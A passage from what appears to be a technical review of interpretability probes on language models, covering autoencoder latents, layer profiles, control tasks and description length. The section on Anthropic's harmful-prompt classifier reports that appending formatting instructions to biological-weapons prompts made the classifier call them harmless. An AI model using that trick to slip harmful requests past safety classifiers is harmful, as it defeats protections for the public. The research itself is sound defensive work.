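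Gallifant and colleagues' method is also harder to interpret than a probe on 16 latents. Each latent adds either its full weight or nothing, so the score can be divided exactly among latents, but there are at least 16,000 of them. The score can't be divided among tokens, because each latent's activations are summed across tokens before the threshold is applied. For example, if a latent has an activation of 0.6 at each of two tokens, the sum passes the threshold, but neither activation would pass alone.

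Newer autoencoders have not changed these results much. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight but statistically insignificant improvement over time. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly beat other autoencoders on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), a different training method made SAE probes substantially better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but probes on the raw activations still did better.

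With real language models, it is hard to tell whether the autoencoders are at fault, because nobody knows which concepts an ideal autoencoder would find. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known features. Linear probes detected those features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder, so the autoencoders were missing information that a linear probe could recover. The probes were trained on more than a million labeled examples, however, so this result is little evidence about cases where labels are scarce.

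*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes data with more concepts than dimensions, on which linear probes fail when familiar concepts appear in combinations missing from the training set.

### What the latents explained

Even if latents don't make a probe more accurate, they may help someone understand its mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues give an example with a probe that detects the phrase "living room". A single latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when they translated the test texts into French.

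The researchers first suspected that the probe was relying on irrelevant latents, such as one described as responding to materials in scientific experiments. They asked a language model to rank the probe's eight latents by relevance, using only their descriptions. Keeping just the most relevant one raised the AUROC on French text by only 0.024. So they translated "living room" into 15 languages and measured the main latent's activation on each version. It was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Its description didn't mention language, so someone reading it couldn't have predicted the probe's failure on French text.

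Some automatic descriptions are wrong. One latent distinguished places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The latent was an excellent input for the probe, and its contribution to each score was correct, but a person who trusted the description would think the probe had learned a strange shortcut.

In other cases, a latent exposes a real shortcut in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated human writing from ChatGPT text in one dataset with an AUROC of 0.82. It fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. When they checked the dataset, the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

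But an ordinary probe could have exposed it too. A logistic regression probe run over 2.8 million tokens of general text gave its highest scores to punctuation. The latents still have practical advantages. Public websites already describe many of them, and a probe on several latents can reveal several separate cues, whereas the highest-scoring tokens of an ordinary probe may show only the strongest one.

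They found something similar in CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent that fires on ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of those labels looked wrong. In a sample of 1,000, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression again revealed the same problem.

On the sentences where the vote and the labels disagreed, the single latent agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the two classifiers were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences where the labels were right. With only one input, it was less able to learn the labels, including the mistaken ones.

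The best evidence that latents can explain a classifier comes from Anthropic's experiment on detecting harmful prompts about biological weapons. Bricken and colleagues noticed a latent whose large negative weight pushed the classifier towards "harmless". It fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as a request for 2,000 words with headings in italics. Such instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts in the training data.

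If this explanation was right, adding formatting instructions to a harmful prompt should make the classifier call it harmless. The researchers wrote three endings with formatting instructions and added each to 300 harmful prompts. The classifier called nearly all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless, and so did the classifier trained on raw activations. The two classifiers therefore shared the weakness found by examining the latent.

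For comparison, they also looked for endings with the raw activations, using the coordinates with the largest weights and the texts that activated them most. This suggested polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which had far less effect. It would have been fairer to search for the texts that the whole raw-activation classifier scored highest and lowest, which is how Kantamneni and colleagues found the punctuation problem with an ordinary probe.

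Anthropic also found that a classifier trained only on the reconstruction error performed about as well as one trained on the latents. The error can therefore contain plenty of information about the label, and an explanation based only on latents may leave out something important. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty makes activations too small, so a little of each latent's direction remains in the error.

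### Testing the descriptions

A description based only on the texts that activate a latent most can depend on the dataset, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found for the apparent meanings of coordinates in BERT. Lamsiyah and colleagues call this weak evidence. They consider the evidence stronger if the description correctly predicts which new texts will activate the latent and which won't, and stronger still if the description also holds up on deliberately difficult cases and distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

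The description "mentions of living rooms" would probably have passed an ordinary test on English text, and only a difficult case, such as a translation, would have exposed the problem. The description of the Italian latent would have failed even a simple test on texts about Italian places.

Average scores for description quality can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In several settings, the latents from these autoencoders scored about as well as those from trained models. A good score therefore doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the model has learned.

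An inactive latent is weak evidence that a concept is absent. Autoencoders sometimes learn a specific latent that activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for complaints about pace might not activate on "dragged" because another latent responds to that particular word. The table for this review would then show no contribution from "complaint about pace", although the complaint affected the score.

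### Latents made for one classifier

Autoencoders trained on general text may miss the distinctions that matter for a particular task. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained an autoencoder on the classification dataset. Their method, ClassifSAE, trains the autoencoder together with a small classifier that has to reproduce the language model's decisions from a subset of the latents. It also penalizes latents that are active on more than about 10% of the texts. They used it to explain language models adapted to classify text, not probes on a frozen general-purpose model.

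They extracted 20 concepts for each model and dataset and measured two things. The flip rate is how often removing a concept changed the model's label on texts where the concept was active. The similarity score is higher when the texts that activate a concept resemble one another, as judged by a separate language model. HI-Concept and ConceptSHAP are earlier methods for extracting concepts, and the results are averages over four datasets:

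| Method | BERT: flip rate | BERT: similarity | Llama 8B: flip rate | Llama 8B: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6% | 0.25 | 2.4% | 0.39 |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 0.18 | 7.3% | 0.10 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 2.0% | 0.31 | 16.0% | 0.07 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 0.45 | 17.6% | 0.37 |

Le Bail and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between how much a concept influences the model and how well people can interpret it. The BERT results fit this, since HI-Concept has by far the highest flip rate and the lowest similarity, but the Llama results don't, since ClassifSAE has the highest flip rate and almost the highest similarity. The similarity score is only a rough substitute for asking people. Texts can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the concept, and a clear concept such as sarcasm can appear in texts on different subjects.

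With thousands of latents, a person also needs a way to choose which to inspect. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that ranks latents by the classifier's predictions and mistakes. In the paper's example, a version of BERT sorts news articles into four topics, and the autoencoder has 6,144 latents. A user can find, for instance, the latents that are active on technology articles that the classifier labels "business". This is a sensible way to find candidates, but a latent can be active on many misclassified articles without having caused the mistakes.

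Five doctoral students who work on interpretability tried the tool in two-hour sessions. They generally found the rankings helpful, but some doubted the quality of the latents, partly because they couldn't reproduce a latent's behaviour with their own texts. The display may have contributed to this because it showed only a few words around the most active token. A latent's activation can depend on words outside that snippet, so the latent could respond differently when a user copied the snippet into the tool's test box. Several students asked to see the whole article.

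## Explaining a decision by layers

A probe's score can be explained by what neurons or latents respond to, or more coarsely by layer, as in "the sentiment comes from layer 14". SPIN's score splits exactly into a contribution from each layer, but most explanations by layer compare how well probes perform using different layers.

Researchers commonly compare layers in three ways. The simplest is to train a separate probe on each layer and plot accuracy against depth, as Alain and Bengio did for image networks. The second is to train one probe on a weighted average of all the layers and treat the learned weights as the layers' importance. The third is to add layers to a probe's input one at a time, from the bottom up, and credit each layer with the improvement it brings.

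### Layer weights and cumulative scores in BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used the last two methods on BERT-large, which has 24 layers. Their probe reads a mixture of the hidden states h_lt at token t, where layer 0 is the embedding:

mix_t = γ Σ_l s_l h_lt

The layer weights s_l come from a softmax. Training adjusts them and γ along with the rest of the probe, and the trained weights are the same for every text. The centre of gravity, Σ_l l·s_l, summarises them as an average layer.

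For the cumulative method, they trained one such probe on the embedding alone, another on the embedding and layer 1, and so on:

gain_l = F1(layers 0 to l) − F1(layers 0 to l−1)

expected layer = Σ_l l·gain_l / Σ_l gain_l

The sums start at layer 1, so they leave out whatever a probe can predict from the embedding.

Both measures placed the eight labelling tasks in roughly the order in which older language software ran its steps. Parts of speech came first, then phrases and grammatical dependencies, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which words refer to the same thing). The weights for grammatical tasks were concentrated on a few layers, while those for some semantic tasks were spread almost evenly across the layers.

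However, the two measures often pointed to different layers. The gains were mostly largest in layers 1 to 7, and the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues put the early gains down to examples that a probe can guess from shallow cues. This affects how to interpret the order of the tasks, as an invented example shows:

| | Gain at layer 2 | Gain at layer 18 | Expected layer |
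|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 8 points | 2 points | 5.2 |
| Task B | 2 points | 8 points | 14.8 |

Both tasks improve at the same two layers, and Task B looks much later only because it has fewer easy examples. Entity labelling in BERT was a milder case. Its expected layer was low, even though its score kept improving in the higher layers. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) also cites later research suggesting that some reported layer effects may be artefacts of position and training dynamics.

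To explain a single decision, one can follow the probes' labels for one text through the layers. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the early probes labelled "toronto" as a place. After the probes had identified it as the thing being smoked, the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. Tenney and colleagues interpret this as higher-level information correcting an earlier decision. The order of events fits that interpretation but doesn't prove it. Each depth also has its own probe, so a label can change because the probe changed.

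### One accuracy curve, three answers

Suppose that separate sentiment probes have these accuracies on 1,000 test reviews:

| Layer | Accuracy | Gain over the previous layer |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 60.0% | |
| 1 | 66.0% | 6.0 |
| 2 | 82.0% | 16.0 |
| 3 | 90.5% | 8.5 |
| 4 | 91.0% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 90.8% | −0.2 |

Accuracy peaks at layer 4, first comes within one point of that peak at layer 3, and makes its largest gain at layer 2. Someone building a classifier might choose layer 3, which is nearly as accurate as layer 4 and available sooner. Someone asking where sentiment becomes readable would do better to report the whole rise from layer 1 to layer 3.

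The peak is the least reliable of the three. Layer 4 beats layer 3 by only five reviews. If layer 4's probe is right on 25 reviews that layer 3's gets wrong, and wrong on 20 that layer 3's gets right, the standard error of the difference is √45, or about 6.7 reviews. Picking the highest of many scores also inflates the peak score. Among 32 equally good layers with independent errors, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average, which is nearly two percentage points here. The real bias is smaller because the probes share the same test reviews. Choosing the layer on validation data avoids the bias.

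Exact ties are common when the test set is small or the task is easy. If layers 3, 4 and 5 all score 91.0%, most software returns layer 3, the first maximum it finds, but a loop that replaces its current best whenever a new score is at least as high returns layer 5.

Some real accuracy curves are almost entirely flat. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense. For English, linear probes had an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer. A "best layer" for inflection would therefore mostly reflect noise and the tie-breaking rule. Breaking such ties at random and averaging over many models would put the best layer about halfway up, which could easily be mistaken for a finding about middle layers.

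### Information that stays in the stream

Layer 3's output is still part of the residual stream at layer 5, and a probe can often decode it unless a later block cancels it. A high probe score at a late layer therefore doesn't mean that the layer computed or changed the property.

To check whether a block added the information a probe decodes, one can probe the block's output instead of the residual stream (the running sum of block outputs). Li and Subramani did this for the base form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked". In the middle layers, probes on the residual stream had an accuracy of about 0.6 to 0.9, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for probes on the attention outputs. Much of what the residual-stream probes decoded therefore did not come from attention in the same layer, although the feed-forward blocks may have supplied some of it.

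Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that intermediate results also stay decodable over many tokens. They had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluate nested true-or-false expressions one operation at a time, and probed its hidden states for the result of each operation. In the later layers, probe accuracy stayed above 90% while the model worked through the next two operations.

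Chun and colleagues also calculated manifold capacity, which doesn't require training a classifier. It is 2/N, where N is roughly the number of random dimensions needed to separate the "true" cases from the "false" ones with a flat boundary. Capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote a result, fell almost to its chance level, and rose again when a later operation needed that result. They call the information that a probe can still recover "retention" and the high-capacity state "readiness".

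The residual stream only partly explains the persistence here. It starts afresh from the embedding at each new token, so attention must have carried the earlier result across. High capacity doesn't prove that the model is using a result either, but the probe's accuracy barely reflected the rise and fall in capacity. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports that in BERT, too, parts of speech were easy to decode at every layer, although removing that information did the most damage at layer 11.

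### What layer weights measure

Learned layer weights have a related problem. Write u_k for what layer k adds to the residual stream and u_0 for the embedding, so that the hidden state after layer l is u_0 + u_1 + … + u_l. The weighted average is then

Σ_l s_l h_l = Σ_k (Σ_(l≥k) s_l) u_k

The weight on layer k's addition is the sum of the weights on layer k and every later layer. If the layer weights are 0.2 on the embedding, 0.3 on layer 1 and 0.5 on layer 2, the embedding counts with a weight of 1.0 and layer 1's addition with 0.8. Layer 2's addition counts least, with a weight of 0.5, even though layer 2 has the largest layer weight.

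Because the softmax weights are all positive, such a probe can never give a later addition more weight than an earlier one. This may be why Tenney and colleagues found the highest weights on or just after the last layer that improved the score, since that layer's hidden state is the first to include everything useful. The formula is only approximate for BERT, which rescales the hidden state after each addition.

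Neighbouring layers also have similar hidden states, and when two layers' states are nearly the same, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the mixture. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) observes that the weights form smooth curves over depth, although the probe has no information about layer order, and concludes that BERT adds and removes useful information gradually. But training moves the weights of similar hidden states in similar directions, which could produce much the same curves. The paper also cautions that these weights are learned only from the training data, so they don't show which layers matter for unseen text.

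The size of the activations also matters. The scoring gate of Meyoyan and Del Corro uses the same vector q to score every layer's summary x as tanh(q·x), then applies a softmax to the scores. Suppose two layers have summaries that point in the same direction, but one is ten times as long, so that q·x is 0.2 for the shorter and 2 for the longer. The longer one gets 2.2 times the weight and, because it is also ten times as long, contributes about 22 times as much to the classifier's score. If q·x were negative, the longer one would get less weight than the shorter.

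Activation sizes vary a lot. Li and Subramani found values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas the largest in Llama-3-8B were about 30 to 40.

Meyoyan and Del Corro nevertheless use the gate's weights to explain how their probe detects toxic prompts in Llama-3.2-3B. For prompts correctly classified as toxic, the weight was spread over layers 17 to 28. For those correctly classified as harmless, most of the weight was on layers 27 and 28, with a little on the embedding. They suggest that each kind of prompt is easiest to separate at the layers given the most weight.

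When the probe made a mistake, the layer weights resembled those for the class it predicted, not the true class. Meyoyan and Del Corro mention atypical hidden states, wrong labels and ambiguous prompts as possible reasons. A simpler reason is that the weights help produce the prediction, so they would tend to match it no matter which layers represent toxicity. As with tokens, a layer's contribution to the score (its weight times the classifier's score for that layer's summary) would explain a single decision better than its weight alone.

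### What a layer adds beyond a baseline

A falling accuracy curve can also be misleading. A word's identity is often enough to predict its part of speech, and Li and Subramani found that word identity becomes harder to decode in deeper layers. A part-of-speech probe may therefore get less accurate with depth even if the hidden states lose no information drawn from context.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a way to separate the two. The usual comparison subtracts the performance of a probe on a baseline B, such as the word embedding, from that of a probe on the hidden state h. Conditional probing gives both probes the baseline:

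baselined = performance(h) − performance(B)

conditional = performance(B and h) − performance(B and zeros)

Suppose that 90 out of 100 words always have the same part of speech, and the other 10 could be either of two. A probe on the embedding gets the 90 right and guesses half of the other 10 correctly, for a total of 95. Suppose also that a hidden state encodes the part of speech of the 10 ambiguous words and nothing about the others. If its probe gets those 10 right and guesses half of the 90 correctly, its total is 55. The baselined result is 55 − 95 = −40, which makes the hidden state look useless. A probe given both inputs can get all 100 right, so the conditional result is 100 − 95 = +5, which is what context contributed.

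Hewitt and colleagues measured performance by cross-entropy, in bits. These are some of their results for ELMo, an older model with an embedding layer and two layers that use context:

| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
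| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, conditioning halves the drop from layer 1 to layer 2. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, the baselined curve for part of speech declines in the later layers, while the information that isn't in the embedding persists into much deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning does not change the trend. A conditional result should never be lower than the baselined one, because the probe could ignore the embedding, so the 0.17 for sentiment shows that these estimates contain some error.

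The gains in the five-layer example also use a baseline, the previous layer. Layer 4's half-point gain could mean that another 3 points' worth of sentiment became readable there while 2.5 points' worth became unreadable. A probe given layers 3 and 4 together would show the full 3-point gain. Cumulative scoring mostly avoids this problem because the probe still receives the earlier layers, though only through a weighted average.

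### Layer profiles of current models

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, with more than 144,000 linear probes trained on vision and language models. The probes read each layer at eight places, including the attention output, the feed-forward neurons and the hidden state after the whole layer. In Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, probes usually worked best about 50 to 70% of the way up the model, but the best depth depended on where in the layer they read.

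Choosing the best combination of layer and place within the layer improved accuracy over the final hidden state much more than choosing the best layer alone. For language models, always using the rescaled input to the feed-forward block 60% of the way up the model recovered 86% of this improvement on average. That figure may be a little high, because this fixed choice came from the same experiments. Odonnat and colleagues selected the best combinations by test accuracy, so the gains from those are also optimistic, and the paper describes them as upper bounds.

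The best layer can also depend on the test data. When Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean images and tested them on corrupted ones, the best layer was earlier when the corruption was worse. They tested only vision models, but a sentiment probe might have one best layer for film reviews and another for tweets.

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) compared layers using lenses instead of probes trained on labels. A lens predicts the next token from an activation. It is trained to match the model's final output, so it needs no labels. They made training efficient enough to produce 482 lenses for the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, six per layer plus two more.

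A layer profile can depend considerably on the tool that produced it. For the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, researchers recorded the layer at which each lens's top prediction settled on the model's final one. A kind of lens that needs more compute settled four to five layers earlier on average than those that need less, although the model's computation was the same. This may be partly because a lens trained to match the final output can predict it before the model has completed its intermediate steps.

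The layer a lens identifies can even depend on the random seed. In another experiment, the model answered questions that required two facts, and the lenses were used to choose the layer at which adding the missing information would help most. With three different seeds, one kind of lens gave layer 18 or 19 each time. Another gave layers 22, 24 and 31, and a third gave the final layer twice and layer 10 once.

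A layer profile shows where a given probe or lens can read a property on a given set of texts. It doesn't show which layer computed the property, or where a change would affect the output. Pettyjohn and colleagues tested the last point in Llama-3-8B. They ranked six kinds of component by how much toxicity their lenses detected, and then by how much toxic output fell when they subtracted a toxicity direction at that component. The lenses detected the least toxicity in the feed-forward outputs, but subtracting the direction there reduced toxic output the most. They detected a lot in the feed-forward inputs, but subtracting the direction there made the output more toxic.

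The two rankings had a correlation of −0.43. With only six kinds of component, random rankings would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 40% of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the most visible places are generally the worst ones to change, but the feed-forward inputs are a clear case in which visibility was a bad guide to where to make changes.

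## Checking what a high score is due to

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what researchers want to learn about the language model. The probe may have learned most of the task during its own training, for example by memorising which label goes with which word. Or it may rely on surface features of the text, such as particular words or formatting, that happen to correlate with the label in the dataset. Researchers have developed tests for both problems.

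### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe could do by itself by giving it a control task that the language model had no chance to learn. The original task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary. If "dog" got "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test texts counted as an adverb. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

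These are results for the first context layer of ELMo, in per cent:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, through a 10-number bottleneck | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes score about equally well on parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have reached its 97.3% largely by memorising words. That possibility makes its score weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slightly lowered selectivity, although it was then the most popular way to restrain a probe.

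Restricting the probe can also hide real information. In a task that involved finding the word each word depends on grammatically, a non-linear probe reached 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for the closest equivalent to a linear probe. The non-linear probe's selectivity was −0.7, so it is hard to tell whether the extra three points came from structure that a simpler probe can't extract or from memorising.

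In a control task for whole texts, the random labels have to follow something that recurs across texts. If every film review gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new reviews, so the control can't detect shortcuts that carry over to them. One could instead give each film a random label that all its reviews share. A probe that predicts those labels for new reviews of the same films must be recognising the films, and it could use the same ability to predict sentiment, because some films get mostly good reviews.

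*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls of this kind. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from the model's written reasoning into a run without reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using information beyond position.

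*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity because the random task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the best possible classifier for the random task simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the activations can't contain the control labels. The paper's own kind of probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but another test in the paper suggested otherwise.

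This objection seems right. The hidden state usually encodes which word it belongs to, and the word determines the random tag. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can extract word identity from the layer. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, the same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first context layer and 31.4 on its second, although it was slightly less accurate on the second (96.6%). The probe's capacity hadn't changed, so the difference must come from the layers. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from easier access to word identity rather than a better representation of parts of speech.

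A selectivity score also needs more data than a single accuracy, because both of the accuracies it compares contain errors. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) show in *On the data requirements of probing* that the guaranteed margin of error is twice as wide for a control-task difference as for a single accuracy. With the kind of guarantee they use, the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, so the difference needs four times as many examples to reach the same margin.

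### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard a probe has to work for its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states predict the labels well, a probe can compress them. Given a probe that both people have, the labels cost

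−Σ_i log₂ p(y_i | h_i)

bits, which is the probe's cross-entropy, summed over the examples. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice must pay for that too. The description length is the total cost. A probe that has memorised thousands of arbitrary facts is expensive to send, however accurate it is.

There are two ways to calculate the total. The variational code gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value, and adds to the total the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far these distributions depart from ones agreed in advance. With the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first block of labels without compression, both people train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process for each remaining block.

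Suppose we apply the online code to 1,000 reviews, once with sentiment labels and once with a random label for each film.

| Labels sent | Bits per label, sentiment | Bits per label, random |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total bits | 330 | 540 |

The two probes may end up almost equally accurate, but the sentiment probe learned its task from far fewer examples, which makes its online code shorter.

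Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths below, in thousands of bits, are from the variational code. Encoding the labels without a probe would take about 5,100.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
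| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because the embedding identifies the word, which determines its random tag but not whether "love" is a noun. The code length still shows that the random tags were much harder to learn. The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

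Description length is also less sensitive than accuracy to arbitrary choices such as probe design and random seed. At the embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones in eight of ten probe designs, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed changed how layers 1 and 2 ranked by accuracy but not by description length.

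### Comparing with an untrained model

If a probe does equally well on a language model with random weights, its score can't be due to anything the model learned. Probes on trained and random models often get surprisingly similar scores. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but replaced the layers above them with an untrained network. A linear probe on this network tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. Random layers still mix each word's embedding with those of its neighbours, and a probe can learn to use the mixture. The two networks differed more in selectivity, which was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer.

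Voita and Titov made a similar comparison on seven tasks, which gives a rough idea of how much context helps without training. For part-of-speech tags in a larger dataset, the variational code was 483,000 bits long with the embedding alone, 273,000 with an untrained first layer and 209,000 with the trained one. The untrained layer therefore achieved 77% of the trained layer's reduction in code length. With the online code, it achieved 62%.

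The variational and online codes agree only partly, despite the published conclusion that they agree. For labelling phrases, the untrained layer provided 53% of the saving under one code and 12% under the other. For coreference at layer 2, the untrained network even scores better than the trained one under the variational code, but worse under the online code. Description length is therefore safer for ranking representations that differ a lot than for drawing conclusions from the exact ratios.

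If a probe scores clearly higher on a trained model than on an untrained one, training made the label easier to predict, but the comparison doesn't show why. Training also makes a model better at recognising topics and styles, and a probe can use those instead of the property the label describes.

### Why a linear probe isn't automatically safe

People often prefer linear probes because a more expressive probe's success is weaker evidence about the model, as the forum post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* argues. But *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that a linear probe can do well on a network that has learned nothing about the label, provided the network has enough random features.

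Suppose that a text has some underlying quantity z, and each neuron's activation is

h_j = cos(w_j z + b_j)

with random w_j and b_j. No single neuron measures z. But a weighted sum of enough different waves can approximate any sufficiently smooth function of z, including z itself, z² and many others. A linear probe only has to find the weights. The general result, which comes from older work on random features, says that the probe's error can be made as small as one likes by adding more features. It doesn't say how many a particular task needs.

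Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also run the prediction backwards. The reverse test fits the best linear prediction of the activations from the label variables, and calculates the share of the activations' variance that it explains:

R²_reverse = 1 − E‖h − Wz − μ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

Here z holds the label variables, W and μ are fitted, and E means the average over inputs. This quantity will be close to 1 if the activations mostly vary with z, and low if z is just one of many things a linear probe could extract from them.

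They tested this in a simulation in which z was a pair of random numbers. A fixed layer of 256 random waves turned z into the input of a small network, and a linear readout tried to recover z from the network's output. These are the results with 1,024 output features:

| Network | z predicted from activations | Activations predicted from z |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | About 1 | About 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.784 |
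| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.994 |

The reverse test distinguishes these networks, but the ordinary probe does not. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, probably matters for the same reason that an L2 penalty helped with low-variance directions. Reading z from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty favors networks that put z in directions with more variance.

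With r label variables, the reverse score can't exceed the share of variance in the r largest principal directions. If the largest principal direction has 10% of the variance, a single sentiment score can explain at most 10%. A reverse score of 0.04 would then be 40% of the maximum, even though it looks low.

The pretrained models that Kutluozen and colleagues tested were all vision models, and they leave language models to future work. On one of them, DINOv3-B/16, the ordinary probe for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes explained 88% of the variance. With random weights, the same network reached 33%, or 66% when they tuned the penalty, so random features did not match the trained network on this task. The reverse scores were 0.18 and 0.02.

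On two other image benchmarks, the pretrained network scored higher than the random networks in the ordinary direction but lower in reverse. The random networks' activations varied along very few dimensions on these benchmarks, which makes a high reverse score easier to get. Comparing each score with its ceiling is therefore important.

I expect low reverse scores for most properties of text, because a hidden state has to hold everything needed to predict later words, and sentiment is a small part of that. A low score would show that sentiment isn't the main difference between hidden states, but the model could still encode sentiment and use it. People who use probes don't usually want to claim that the property they study is the main difference.

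### Predicting activations from many features

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, apply a related idea to BERT and to wav2vec2, a speech model. Their encoding probe predicts the hidden states from several groups of labelled features at once. They then remove one group, refit the probe, and measure the increase in unexplained variance. Because the other groups remain in the probe, the increase reflects only what the removed group adds to them.

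Measuring how much the predictions worsen when a property's features are removed gives a common scale for properties that are otherwise hard to compare. In the basic wav2vec2 model, removing the features for speech sounds damaged the predictions more than removing those for speaker identity, even though ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%. In the top layers of a version trained to recognise speakers, speaker identity accounted for nearly everything that the features could explain. A probe could still decode speech sounds from those layers, although the speech-sound features contributed almost nothing to the predictions.

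Shen and colleagues tested whether probes that decode grammar from BERT are just recognising words. Removing the grammatical features from their encoding probe made its predictions worse even when it still had word vectors, so they conclude that BERT encodes some grammar independently of word identity. However, their grammatical features include the word's position and the length of the sentence. BERT receives each token's position as input, so some of the independent contribution may come from position instead of grammar. Removing these two features separately would show how much.

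Shen and colleagues note that the method is observational, so it can't show what the model uses. A group's contribution also depends on how many features it has and how well they describe the property.

### Probes that depend on particular words

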